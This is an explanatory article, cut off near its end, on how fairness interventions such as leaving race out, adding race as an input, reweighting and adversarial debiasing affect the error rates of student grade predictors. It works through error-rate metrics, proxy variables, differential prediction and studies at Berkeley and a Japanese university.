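# Comparing fairness interventions for student grade prediction: leaving race out, adding race, adversarial debiasing and reweighting

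## What grade predictors do and how their errors are counted by group

A grade predictor is a statistical model that estimates a student's grade in a course before the student has finished it. Universities train these models on their own records of past enrolments and final grades. The models' errors differ between racial groups. For example, a model may underestimate good students more often in one group and fail to identify struggling students more often in another. Researchers have tried four main remedies: leaving race out of the model, adding race as an input, making some training examples count more than others (reweighting), and training the model against a second model that predicts race from the first one's internal numbers (adversarial debiasing). Whether any of these has worked depends on which errors one counts.

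### What universities do with a predicted grade

A grade predictor usually relies mainly on a student's transcript, which lists the courses completed and the grades in them. It often also uses the courses the student is taking now, and sometimes the student's major or family background. For each current course, it gives a probability for every possible grade, perhaps 55% for an A, 30% for a B and 15% for anything lower. To turn these probabilities into a decision, someone has to choose which grades count as good and how high the probability of a good grade must be before the model predicts one.

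Many institutions first adopted AI across campus to predict grades, according to Jiang and Pardos (2021) in *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction*. Some used the predictions to flag "at risk" students to staff, and others to tell selected students about support or to show students a live estimate of their chance of passing. Georgia State University, a much-cited adopter, now generates more than 100,000 alerts a year, according to The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office*. Each alert goes to the student's advisor, who decides whether to arrange a meeting or only send a routine email. Bay (2026), in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*, describes a newer system at Austin Community College, which began rolling out to about 46,000 students in fall 2026. Many early-warning systems predict dropout rather than a course grade, but the two kinds of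 model share most of their inputs and have much the same fairness problems.

A second use is advising students on courses. In *Goal-based Course Recommendation*, Jiang, Pardos and Wei (2018) built a system for students who want to prepare for a hard course. It suggests only preparatory courses in which the model predicts the student will do well. *A Hybrid AI Framework for Academic Advising* (2026) combines grade prediction with a rule-based expert system for the same general purpose.

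Grade predictions can influence which major a student pursues. *Under a Watchful Eye* (Barshay and Aslanian, 2019) follows Keenan Robinson, a Georgia State student with a B average who wanted to become a nurse. The university's software vendor had analysed ten years of records and found about 800 early courses whose grades predicted later success. A B-minus in first-year English was a bad sign for a future nurse but not for a future accountant. Robinson's file showed a yellow warning, and his adviser pointed him towards respiratory therapy, where pay averages about $11,000 a year less. Black students made up more than 40% of the university's students, a third of its nursing graduates and almost half of its respiratory therapy graduates. Georgia State told The EDU Ledger that it never uses the scores to exclude anyone from a competitive major, and its overall graduation rates for Black students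 have risen a great deal. Still, nobody can say whether the software was wrong about Robinson, because he left the nursing track and a prediction can be checked only if the student takes the course.

Accurate predictions can also do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite an early-warning system that led more students to drop courses, and a planning tool that showed students past grade distributions and lowered their averages by a quarter of a grade point. They suspect that showing students grade data directly can lead them to believe that a path is closed to them or that effort will make no difference.

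### Counting the errors

Take an invented group of 100 students in one course, 60 of whom will earn an A. The model gets most of them right.

| | Model predicts an A | Model predicts less than an A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student earns an A | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Student earns less than an A | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that come out right: (48 + 28) / 100, or 76%. The true positive rate (TPR) looks only at the students who earn the A, and is the share of them for whom the model predicts it: 48 / 60, or 80%. The true negative rate (TNR) looks only at the students who fall short, and is the share of them for whom the model predicts that: 28 / 40, or 70%. The group's base rate, the share who in fact earn the A, is 60%. These four numbers hang together:

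accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76.

In a second group of 100, only 40 students will earn an A. The model predicts an A for 28 of those 40 and correctly predicts less than an A for 48 of the other 60, so accuracy is again 76%. The model also predicts the right number of As in each group, 60 in the first and 40 in the second, so an auditor who checked only accuracy and these totals would pass it. But TPR in the second group is 70% and TNR is 80%, the reverse of the first. Students who will earn an A have a 30% chance of being underestimated in the second group, compared with 20% in the first. Students who will earn less than an A are more likely to be wrongly predicted an A in the first group.

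The harm from each error depends on how the prediction is used. When a high predicted grade gives students an opportunity, such as a place in an advanced course or a recommendation to try one, a low TPR shuts out capable students. When a low predicted grade brings help, a low TNR leaves struggling students without it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, illustrate both errors with an imagined advisor working through a list of forty names. The model has flagged a first-generation student who is managing well, largely because of her postcode and funding source. She takes up a scarce appointment and gets the message that the college doubts her. An international student who is struggling in his third language is not on the list, because most past international students finished. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, warn that instructors may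 also lower their expectations of a flagged student and so bring about the poor result.

Studies of dropout often count dropping out as the positive outcome, which swaps the true positive and true negative rates. The "true positive rate" in such a study is the share of future dropouts the model correctly identifies, which is the TNR when success is the positive outcome. A reader who misses the switch may be wrong about which group a model harms.

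An average error can hide large differences between students, even before they are grouped by race. In *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, Dong and Buchakjian-Tweedy (2026) predicted assignment scores for 175 student records from an undergraduate AI course. Their best model overall was off by about 3 points on average, but nearly everyone had scored above 90. The lowest-scoring quarter of students, whom an early-warning system is meant to find, accounted for 62.1% of the total error, with an average miss of 7.3 points.

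### Four criteria of fairness

Y is 1 if the student earns the good grade and 0 if not, Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y, and G is the student's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) is the probability that the model predicts the good grade for a student in group g.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive good predictions at the same rate. For any two groups g and h:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = h)

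The invented model fails by 20 points because it predicts an A for 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a model can satisfy the criterion by picking the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that even a model that predicted every grade correctly would violate the criterion if base rates differed between the groups. Kizilcec and Lee accept the second objection but see some use in the criterion for stating the long-run goal of a university where groups do equally well.

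The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that software from the company EAB rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of their White peers. This is a serious gap in who gets the label, but it does not show whether the labels were wrong more often for Black students, because the figure does not include who later dropped out.

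Equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced, brings in the true outcome. It requires the same TPR in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = h)

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the same requirement for the students who fall short:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = g) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = h)

Many papers state this second half as equal false positive rates, which is the same requirement because the false positive rate is 1 − TNR. Kizilcec and Lee describe a dropout model that identifies 60% of future dropouts and wrongly flags 20% of those who stay, among both men and women. If staying is the positive outcome, the TPR is 80% and the TNR is 60% for both groups, so equalized odds holds. Both halves matter for grade prediction because, as Jiang and Pardos argue, equal TPR protects the opportunities that a good prediction opens, while equal TNR protects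 the opportunity to get help.

A real model's rates never match exactly across groups, so the gap has to be measured. Jiang and Pardos use the range (the highest group's value minus the lowest group's) and the standard deviation across groups, and treat smaller values as fairer. In the invented example, the range is 10 points for TPR, 10 for TNR and zero for accuracy. A small range doesn't prove that a model is good, so it has to be read alongside the rates themselves. Hardt and colleagues point out that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalized odds. If a model predicts an A for every student, every group has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%.

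Calibration concerns the probability that the model puts out and not the yes-or-no prediction. If S is the predicted probability of a good grade, calibration within groups requires, for every value s and every group g:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Among students with a predicted 70% chance of earning the good grade, about 70% should earn it, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise the same score means different things for different groups, which gives people who act on it a reason to treat the groups differently. The EDU Ledger reports that researchers have found community-college models with this problem, in which Black students succeeded more often than White students with the same risk score.

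Calibration alone guarantees little. A model that gave every student in the first invented group a 60% chance and every student in the second a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help an advisor distinguish between students in the same group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that calibration and equal error rates conflict except in special cases.

All these criteria apply to yes-or-no predictions or to the scores behind them, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns scores into predictions. If the invented university predicted an A only when the probability passed 70% instead of 50%, it would predict fewer As, so in both groups TPR would fall or stay the same and TNR would rise or stay the same. Someone also has to choose which grade counts as good. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance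 prediction problems*, compared fairness measures on several educational datasets and found that both the measure and the grade threshold affect the result.

### Where unequal errors come from

Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, separate two sources of the problem, and Jiang and Pardos apply the same division to grade prediction. One source is correlation. Inputs such as a postcode or a surname carry information about race, and so may a pattern of earlier courses and grades. If one group has earned fewer As in the past, a model that learns this connection will predict lower grades for that group, including for students who are about to earn an A. The group's TPR falls, and its TNR tends to rise because lower predictions also correctly identify more of the students who won't earn an A.

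The correlation may lie in the grades themselves. Kizilcec and Lee list several reasons why college grades can understate what disadvantaged students achieve: unequal access to learning resources, anxiety about confirming a stereotype, and bias by graders. This limits what the two-by-two table can show, because TPR and TNR are measured against the recorded grade. A model that perfectly reproduced a biased grader's grades would score 100% on both.

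The other source is group size. Training adjusts a model to make its total error small, and a small group contributes little to that total. If accuracy falls by ten points for a group that makes up 0.2% of the data, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 points. When one set of patterns cannot fit every group, the model fits the largest group. Kizilcec and Lee cite a dropout study in which training data with too many men made predictions less accurate for women.

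Correlation and scarcity call for different remedies. Hiding race from a model, or training it against an adversary, is meant to address correlation, while reweighting by group size is meant to address scarcity. In a given case the two problems can be hard to tell apart. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of college-success prediction, found symptoms of both, as its models predicted worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic students and were also less accurate for them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) recommends identifying the source of the error before choosing a remedy. It splits each group's error into the part caused by a model too simple for the data, the part caused by chance variation in a limited sample, and the part that no model could remove given the available inputs. If the error comes from the sample, collecting better data may do more than adding a fairness constraint.

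### The Berkeley study

Jiang and Pardos tested all four interventions on one university's grades and ranked them, so their study is a natural running example. The data come from the University of California, Berkeley, and cover 82,309 undergraduates with 1.97 million course enrolments from spring 2012 to fall 2019. They included only lecture courses with at least 20 enrolments over the whole period. As well as grades, the university supplied each student's race, gender, parental income at admission and entry status.

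The predictor is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network. A recurrent network works through a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Here each step is a semester. The LSTM updates its summary by a simple rule:

new summary = forget × old summary + input × new information

"Forget" and "input" are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes each semester. A forget value near 0 erases an entry, and a value near 1 keeps it. Jiang and colleagues, who used the same design on earlier Berkeley data, chose it because some old grades are irrelevant to later ones.

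The network takes a student's grades as a long row of zeros and ones. Each course has one slot for each letter grade and two more for pass and no-pass, and a 1 marks the grade the student received. The network also takes the list of courses for the semester it is predicting, since a student taking two demanding courses at once has less time for each. It outputs grade probabilities for each course.

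Training gradually changes the network's weights to reduce the sum of its penalties, or "losses", over only the courses each student took. The loss for each course is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the student's actual grade, so it is about 0.2 if that probability was 80% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Reweighting and adversarial debiasing both work by changing this sum.

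The network was trained on the semesters up to summer 2018. Fall 2018 was used for validation, which means checking versions of the model during development, and fall 2019 was used for the final test. The training, validation and test data are in a ratio of 13 to 1 to 1. Testing on a later semester resembles real use, where a university predicts future grades, but it also means that every figure in the final comparison comes from a single term.

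Jiang and Pardos calculate error rates by dividing grades into two groups, A-minus or higher and B-plus or lower. The higher group makes up 56.12% of enrolments, so the split is roughly even. A cut at B would have left fewer than a fifth of grades in the lower group. However, the lower group includes a great many students who are doing perfectly well. TNR in this study is the share of students with a B-plus or lower whom the model identifies, so it may be a poor guide to how well the model would find students about to fail.

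White, Asian and international students account for 77.42% of enrolments. The four groups that the university counts as underrepresented (Chicano/Latino, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander students) account for 17.03%, and students who declined to state their race for the other 5.55%. Pacific Islanders are only about 0.2% of students. The paper gives A rates over the whole period only as ranges, 55–65% for the three large groups and 35–55% for the four underrepresented ones. It does print accuracy, TPR and TNR for each group in the test semester, and from these the accuracy formula yields the base rates:

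| Group | Share of fall 2019 enrolments with an A |
|---|---|
| White | 61% |
| International | 58% |
| Asian | 57% |
| Native American | 52% |
| Chicano/Latino | 45% |
| African American | 42% |
| Pacific Islander | 42% |

The evidence for the smallest groups is thin. By the same arithmetic, the percentages for Pacific Islanders fit a test set of just 148 enrolments, 62 of them with an A, and those for Native Americans fit 300. One changed prediction among those 62 moves the Pacific Islander TPR by 1.6 points. Since the range depends only on the highest and lowest groups, a few students can change it.

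The 2021 study uses grades only up to 2019, before the pandemic and before students had chatbots. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found somewhat higher grade averages and fewer failures and withdrawals at one university once language models became available. Courses whose instructors had not changed their classes in response averaged 0.24 grade points above the rest. If As have become more common at Berkeley too, or more common in some groups than in others, the base rates in the table no longer describe its students, and a model trained on the old grades would learn outdated rates.

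## Leaving race out of the model

The simplest response to unequal errors is to build the grade predictor without race as an input. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and the result is a race-blind model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) formally defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as race. An auditor could therefore certify a model as race-blind by checking only its inputs, whereas demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all require comparing the model's output across groups.

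### The case for a race-blind model

The main argument is equal treatment. A race-blind model gives the same prediction to two students with the same transcript and current courses. A model that uses race may not, and the difference will often go against students from disadvantaged groups because, as *Inside the Black Box* points out, such a model extrapolates from past outcomes. An adviser would find it hard to explain to a Black student why a White student with identical grades was predicted to do better.

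A race-blind model is also simpler to run. Nobody has to decide how to code students of mixed race or those who decline to state their race. The loss of accuracy may be small. McConvey and colleagues cite work on Wisconsin public schools in which models built on community-level data, without explicit race or gender, predicted as well as models built on data about individuals.

Universities in the United States also have a legal reason to leave race out. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended the consideration of race in college admissions. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) concludes that an admissions algorithm with a race variable is now unlawful, while one that predicts academic achievement from test scores, high school grades and advanced courses is not, even though all of these correlate with race. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a study from the testing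 company ACT, Sanchez (2025) treats the ruling as a reason to keep race out of grade prediction altogether and reports no notable bias from doing so. But the ruling was about admissions, and predicting enrolled students' grades in order to offer them tutoring is a different decision, though a university's lawyers may still prefer caution. Rules differ in other countries. Canadian human rights frameworks, for example, permit the use of demographic data to promote equity, according to McConvey and colleagues.

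### How the other inputs reveal race

After the race column is removed, other inputs, such as a postcode or a surname, can still reveal information about race. Such inputs are called proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model has no data on skin colour but marks down everyone from a postcode where many people have defaulted on loans. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a combination of inputs can be a proxy even if no single input is.

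Student records contain many possible proxies for race. The college model that McConvey and colleagues studied has 46 inputs, including partial postcode, first language, citizenship status and country of permanent residence. Another input, the student's source of funding, turned out to indicate little beyond whether the student was domestic or international, so deleting residency status but keeping the funding field would have changed almost nothing. A predictor that uses only transcripts, like the one at Berkeley, has no postcodes, but an advanced course in a language that a student grew up speaking may be quite informative about the student's race.

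Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, measured how much of the gap between groups' predictions remains when race or gender is left out of the model. Their largest dataset with a race variable covers 20,798 students at 163 US law schools and is used to predict first-year grades from race, gender, admission test score and undergraduate average. They compared groups' predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one group's predictions would have to shift to match the other's. The distance was 1.03 with race and gender among the inputs and 0.47 without them. Leaving them out therefore removed about half of the gap, and the rest came through the test score and undergraduate average. For 395 Portuguese school pupils taking mathematics, leaving out gender did not reduce the gap (0.73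 before, 0.74 after).

Like demographic parity, these distances compare predictions, not errors. Kim and Kim conclude that deletion is not a reliable way to achieve fairness. That is right if fairness means similar predictions for every group, but their law school figures don't show whether the race-blind model was wrong more often about one group than another.

### Testing for proxies

The usual test is to try to predict race from the remaining inputs. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) calls a model that does this a proxy model. The analyst trains it on some of the students to predict their recorded race from the same inputs the grade predictor will receive, then checks its predictions on the other students.

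The area under the curve (AUC) is a better score for this test than accuracy. If 80% of students belong to one group, a model that always guesses that group is right 80% of the time without using any of the inputs. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score for membership than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The analyst can then remove inputs and see how far the AUC falls. It is best to remove related inputs together, because if postcode and high school carry the same information, removing only one will hardly change the AUC.

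Some inputs reveal race almost completely. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity* (2022) predicted the race of voters in four US states from little more than surname and address, training each model on three states and testing it on the fourth. The AUC was between 0.8 and 1 for most groups, but only 0.5 to 0.7 for the "other" category, which mixes many backgrounds. A low AUC for such a category may mean only that its members have little in common.

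A high AUC shows only that a grade predictor could reconstruct race. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) examines the trained model itself, looking for parts whose output is associated with the protected attribute and also affects the final decision. In one example, the researchers removed gender from a Japanese credit dataset and trained a decision tree on the remaining data to see whether it would make up for the missing column. It hardly did, since its decisions had almost no association with gender. A simpler check for a grade predictor is to measure how well its predicted grades alone identify a student's race, although if grades differ between groups, there will be some association even when the model uses no proxy improperly.

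Auditing a model that leaves race out still requires the university to keep race in its records. Some auditors who lack recorded race guess it from surname and address instead. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that this is risky because each guessed group is a mixture of real ones. For example, if the true gap between two groups is 10 points and 20% of the people in each guessed group really belong to the other, the audit will find a gap of 6 points, provided the mistaken guesses are otherwise random.

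It is often unclear what to do about a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observe that criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision may also be reliable proxies for group membership. Earlier grades are the obvious example. Kim and Kim built models intended to give each student the prediction that the student would have received as a member of the other group. For the Portuguese mathematics pupils, this meant discarding every input that gender appeared to influence, including study time, absences and the marks from the first two terms. The typical error of a linear model rose from about 2 marks to more than 4. A university could probably drop postcodes from a grade prediction model with little loss, but the model would be useless without earlier grades.

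### One rule for two groups

A race-blind model can also go wrong with no proxies at all. Imagine two groups of students, X and Y, with exactly the same spread of prior grades. Group X makes up 80% of students and group Y 20%. On average, their grades next term follow these rules:

group X: next-term GPA = 0.6 + 0.8 × prior GPA

group Y: next-term GPA = 0.3 + 0.8 × prior GPA

Something that the university doesn't record, such as longer hours of paid work, costs students in group Y 0.3 grade points. A race-blind model sees only prior GPA, so it has to use one rule for everyone. Ordinary regression keeps the slope of 0.8, which is right for both groups, and sets the constant at the weighted average of the two:

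0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

For students with a prior GPA of 3.0, this works out as follows:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average next term | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Race-blind prediction | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Prediction minus actual | −0.06 | +0.24 |

The model underpredicts group X by 0.06 and overpredicts group Y by 0.24, at every level of prior GPA. The errors cancel across the whole student body, so the model looks unbiased overall. Group Y's error is four times as large only because group X has four times as many students, which brings the model's predictions closer to group X's grades.

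The race-blind model overpredicts grades for group Y, the group with lower grades, although people often expect an unfair model to underpredict them. Overprediction does harm when students need a low prediction to get help. Suppose the university offers tutoring to anyone with a predicted GPA below 2.8. Under the race-blind model, only students with a prior GPA below 2.825 get an offer. Students in group Y will on average fall below 2.8 if their prior GPA is under 3.125, so those between 2.825 and 3.125 typically need the tutoring but don't get an offer. In terms of the two-by-two table, overprediction tends to raise a group's TPR and lower its TNR.

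Proxies would partly correct this error. Suppose 60% of group Y and 10% of group X come from one neighbourhood, which has no effect of its own on grades. If the model also receives the neighbourhood, it will learn a constant of 0.42 for students from there and 0.57 for everyone else. The average overprediction for group Y then falls from 0.24 to 0.18, and the average underprediction for group X falls from 0.06 to 0.045. However, group X students from that neighbourhood now receive predictions that are 0.18 too low, compared with 0.06 before.

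Passing the proxy test therefore does not guarantee equal errors across groups. When the groups' true rules differ, a model that cannot detect race at all makes the full error that comes from fitting one rule to all groups. To find that error, an evaluator can subtract past students' actual grades from their predicted grades and average the differences within each group.

### What common equations have got wrong

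Researchers on admissions tests have done this calculation since the 1960s, under the name differential prediction. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966; journal version 1968) called a test biased for a group if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for members of that group. Cleary compared Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the lines relating SAT scores to college grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, in the southwest, the lines did differ significantly, and a single line for both groups overpredicted the grades of Black students. Cleary described the test as slightly biased in their favour, which makes sense for admissions, where a high prediction helps the applicant.

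The College Board, which runs the SAT, has since repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) used records of 223,858 students who entered 171 four-year institutions in 2017. They fitted one equation per institution, without race or gender, to predict first-year GPA. The table gives the average predicted GPA minus the average actual GPA, so a plus sign means the predictions were too high on average.

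| Group | Students | High school GPA only | High school GPA and SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 319 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 658 | +0.17 | +0.12 |
| Black or African American | 16,004 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 47,175 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Asian | 25,209 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| White | 122,750 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Men | 97,080 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
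| Women | 126,778 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

As in the invented example, the equation slightly underpredicts grades for the largest racial group and overpredicts them by more for several smaller groups. Adding SAT scores to high school grades nearly halves the error for Black students, so part of that error came from using high school grades alone. Adding a few semesters of college grades may reduce it further, but we can't tell from these figures. With both high school grades and SAT scores, the equation's error for men is about as large as its error for Black students.

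Marini and colleagues regard the errors as minor. First-year GPAs in their data have a standard deviation of 0.81, and by the usual convention a difference must reach a fifth of a standard deviation to count as even small. With both inputs in the equation, only the error for Pacific Islanders exceeded that threshold. This is a fair point about averages, but an early-warning system uses a cut-off, and as the tutoring example shows, even a modest shift puts students near the cut-off on the wrong side.

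The equations also fit some groups less well than others. High school grades and SAT scores together had a correlation of 0.62 with first-year GPA among White students and 0.52 among Black students. Squaring these correlations shows that the inputs account for about 38% of the variation in grades among White students and 27% among Black students. Correcting a group's average prediction would not make the equations better at distinguishing between students within that group.

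No one has established why the overprediction occurs. Marini and colleagues list explanations from earlier work, including the quality of early schooling, how well students adjust to college, and differences in how strictly courses are graded. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, suggest that high schools may be part of the cause. Black and Hispanic students may more often come from schools whose graduates, whatever their race, do worse in college than their test scores predict. If so, adding high school as an input would reduce the error without using race directly, but it would also give the model a strong proxy for race.

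The error varies from place to place. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Overdeck, found that students from different backgrounds with the same test scores did about equally well at highly selective "Ivy-Plus" colleges. But *Are Algorithms Biased in Education* (2023) found that bias in two community-college models, one for course completion and one for degree completion, could leave at-risk Black students with less help than White students at lower risk. That would fit overprediction of Black students' success, yet The EDU Ledger's account of community-college models describes Black students succeeding more often than White students with the same score. A university therefore cannot assume that its own model errs in a particular direction. An old check will also go out of date, since the College Board reports that SAT scores fell after the pandemic while high school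 averages rose.

### First-term grades at a Japanese university

Japanese universities rarely record race, family income or whether a student's parents went to college, so most of them have to leave race out of their models. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues studied how fair a model can be using only the data such a university has in a student's first weeks. They used records of 2,457 students who entered a private university in 2016 or 2017. The inputs included gender, department, type of admission, high school grades, the high school's national ranking, and scores on Japanese, English and mathematics tests taken soon after arrival.

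The models predicted whether a student's first-term GPA would fall below 2.0, which happened for 19% of students. Yanagiura and colleagues compared "at-risk" students with everyone else, rather than comparing racial groups. Students counted as at risk if they met at least two of four criteria: being male, belonging to the department with the weakest grades, having entered through the athletic and cultural track, and coming from a low-ranking high school. Of the 315 at-risk students, 41.6% fell below 2.0, compared with 15.9% of the rest.

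The researchers tried logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score, and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. They split the data into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and repeated this twenty times. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a random student who falls below 2.0 as riskier than a random student who doesn't.

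| Algorithm | AUC, at-risk students | AUC, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Two of the algorithms separated strong from weak students less well in the at-risk group than among the other students, while random forest separated them better in the at-risk group. Yanagiura and colleagues set the random forest result aside because its probabilities were badly calibrated for the other students. That is reasonable, but they decided it after seeing the results. The differences in AUC are also only a few hundredths, and we can't tell from repeated splits of the same 315 students how much the AUC would change with a new intake.

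The calibration results are more useful to an adviser. Among at-risk students whom logistic regression and XGBoost gave a low chance of falling below 2.0, more did so than predicted. Their records looked fine apart from their group membership, so an early-warning system would have missed some who needed help. The models overpredicted these students' chances of reaching 2.0, the same direction of error that Marini and colleagues found for Black and Hispanic students.

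Three weeks into the term, the university also gives every new student a commercial test of 33 skills, such as planning, teamwork and coping with stress. Adding these scores raised the AUC for both groups, by 0.01 with logistic regression and by 0.03 to 0.04 with XGBoost, but the gaps between the groups hardly changed. The at-risk students with low predicted risk still did worse than predicted.

These models left out race only because the university had no record of it. They did include gender, department, admission type and high school ranking, the four facts that define the at-risk group. They still underestimated the risk for some of its members, so including the facts that define a group does not by itself make a model accurate for everyone in it.

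## Giving the model race as an input

A university that records race can instead give it to the model along with the other inputs. The model can then correct errors that come from applying one rule to every group. But it might also predict lower grades for students because earlier students of the same race got lower grades. *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, the American Educational Research Association's summary of *Inside the Black Box*, raises this concern about admissions, where a college might reject minority applicants because past students of their race had succeeded less often. Which effect is larger depends on the other inputs and on how the university uses the predictions.

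### What a model can learn from race

A neural network takes numbers as input, so Jiang and Pardos coded race as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1, and joined it to the row of past grades. The vector has eight slots, one for each category in Berkeley's records. International students all share one slot, whatever their race, and students who declined to answer share another, so the model treats both as if they were racial groups.

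The simplest thing a model can learn from this row is a different starting point for each group. In the earlier example of groups X and Y, a regression with a race input would find both constants, and the overprediction for group Y would disappear. A model can also learn to weigh the other inputs differently:

predicted GPA = constant for the group + weight for the group × prior GPA

Ordinary regression learns a separate weight on prior GPA for each racial group only if the analyst adds a term that multiplies race by prior GPA. Decision trees and neural networks can learn separate weights without that term. Berkeley's LSTM uses the race row together with the grades when it recomputes its forget and input lists, so race can affect how long an old grade stays in the running summary.

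The right weights may differ by race, since the College Board's equations fitted Black students less well than White students. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give a more extreme, hypothetical example. A firm predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men honestly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. Because the ratings help predict men's sales, a model without gender gives them weight for everyone and underestimates the women. A model with gender would use the ratings only for men, since they carry no information about women. The same could happen with recommendation letters from racially biased teachers. If students from one group earn better college grades than their letters suggest, only a model that includes race can account for the difference.

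A university could go further and train a separate model for each group. Jiang and Pardos tried this at Berkeley, and accuracy fell for every group compared with one model trained on all students. It fell most for Chicano/Latino, African American and Pacific Islander students. Any benefit from fitting a model to each group's differences did not make up for the smaller amount of training data.

### Higher accuracy, lower TPR

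Suppose a university predicts an A whenever the chance of one is above 50%. Group Y has 100 students, 40 of whom will earn an A, and group X is four times as large. Transcripts come in three kinds. For group Y the predictions look like this:

| Transcript | Students in group Y | Will earn an A | Race-blind prediction | Race-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 24 | A | A |
| Middling | 30 | 12 | A | Less than an A |
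| Weak | 40 | 4 | Less than an A | Less than an A |

The two models' predictions differ only for students with middling transcripts. Group X has 120 such students, of whom 72 (60%) will earn an A, and group Y has 30, of whom 12 (40%) will. A race-blind model can't separate the groups, so it predicts an A for all 150 students, because 84 of them (56%) will earn one. A race-aware model predicts an A for group X and less than an A for group Y.

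For group Y, accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, TPR falls from 90% to 60%, and TNR rises from 60% to 90%. Accuracy improves because 18 of the 30 changed predictions became correct and 12 became wrong. But all 12 students whose predictions became wrong will earn an A, and all 18 whose predictions became correct will not. Accuracy and TNR also rise while TPR falls in any group whose predicted chances the model lowers past a shared cut-off, as long as fewer than half of the affected students earn the A.

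If the school offers tutoring to students with low predictions, 18 more students who need tutoring are offered it. If the school gives places in an advanced course to students with high predictions, 12 capable students lose their places, while students in group X with the same transcripts keep theirs.

### Berkeley's two side experiments

At Berkeley, TPR fell and TNR rose for African American students when the network received race. Jiang and Pardos then added gender, family income at admission, entry status and major. Accuracy generally rose for most groups, but the pattern in the error rates also became stronger, with the underrepresented groups' TPR falling further behind that of the large groups and their TNR rising. Because they added these inputs at the same time, the experiment does not show which of them caused the changes. Major also differs from the other inputs because it describes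 what a student chose to study and could improve predictions for purely academic reasons.

In the other experiment, they trained the network with the attributes but removed them before predicting. This was meant to make the attribute inputs absorb race-related information during training, leaving the part of the network that handles grades less biased. Instead, every group had its highest TPR and its lowest TNR. The network predicted success too often for every group, so it missed more of the students who would fall short.

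Jiang and Pardos call this result counter-intuitive. A likely cause is that the network was never trained on students with empty slots. In the earlier example, groups X and Y had constants of 0.6 and 0.3. A regression with a slot for each group could store these as a shared constant of 0.6 with adjustments of 0 and −0.3, or as a shared constant of 0.9 with adjustments of −0.3 and −0.6. The two versions give identical predictions while the slots are filled, but once the slots are empty, the first uses 0.6 for everyone and the second uses 0.9. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so the error after deletion is largely arbitrary. It would be safer to fill the slots with the same average mix of groups for every student, here 80% X and 20% Y. Both versions then give a constant of 0.54, which is correct on average.

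### One predictor, separate decisions

All these comparisons use the same cut-off for every group. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that an institution that wants fairness should change how it uses its predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, rather than change the predictor itself.

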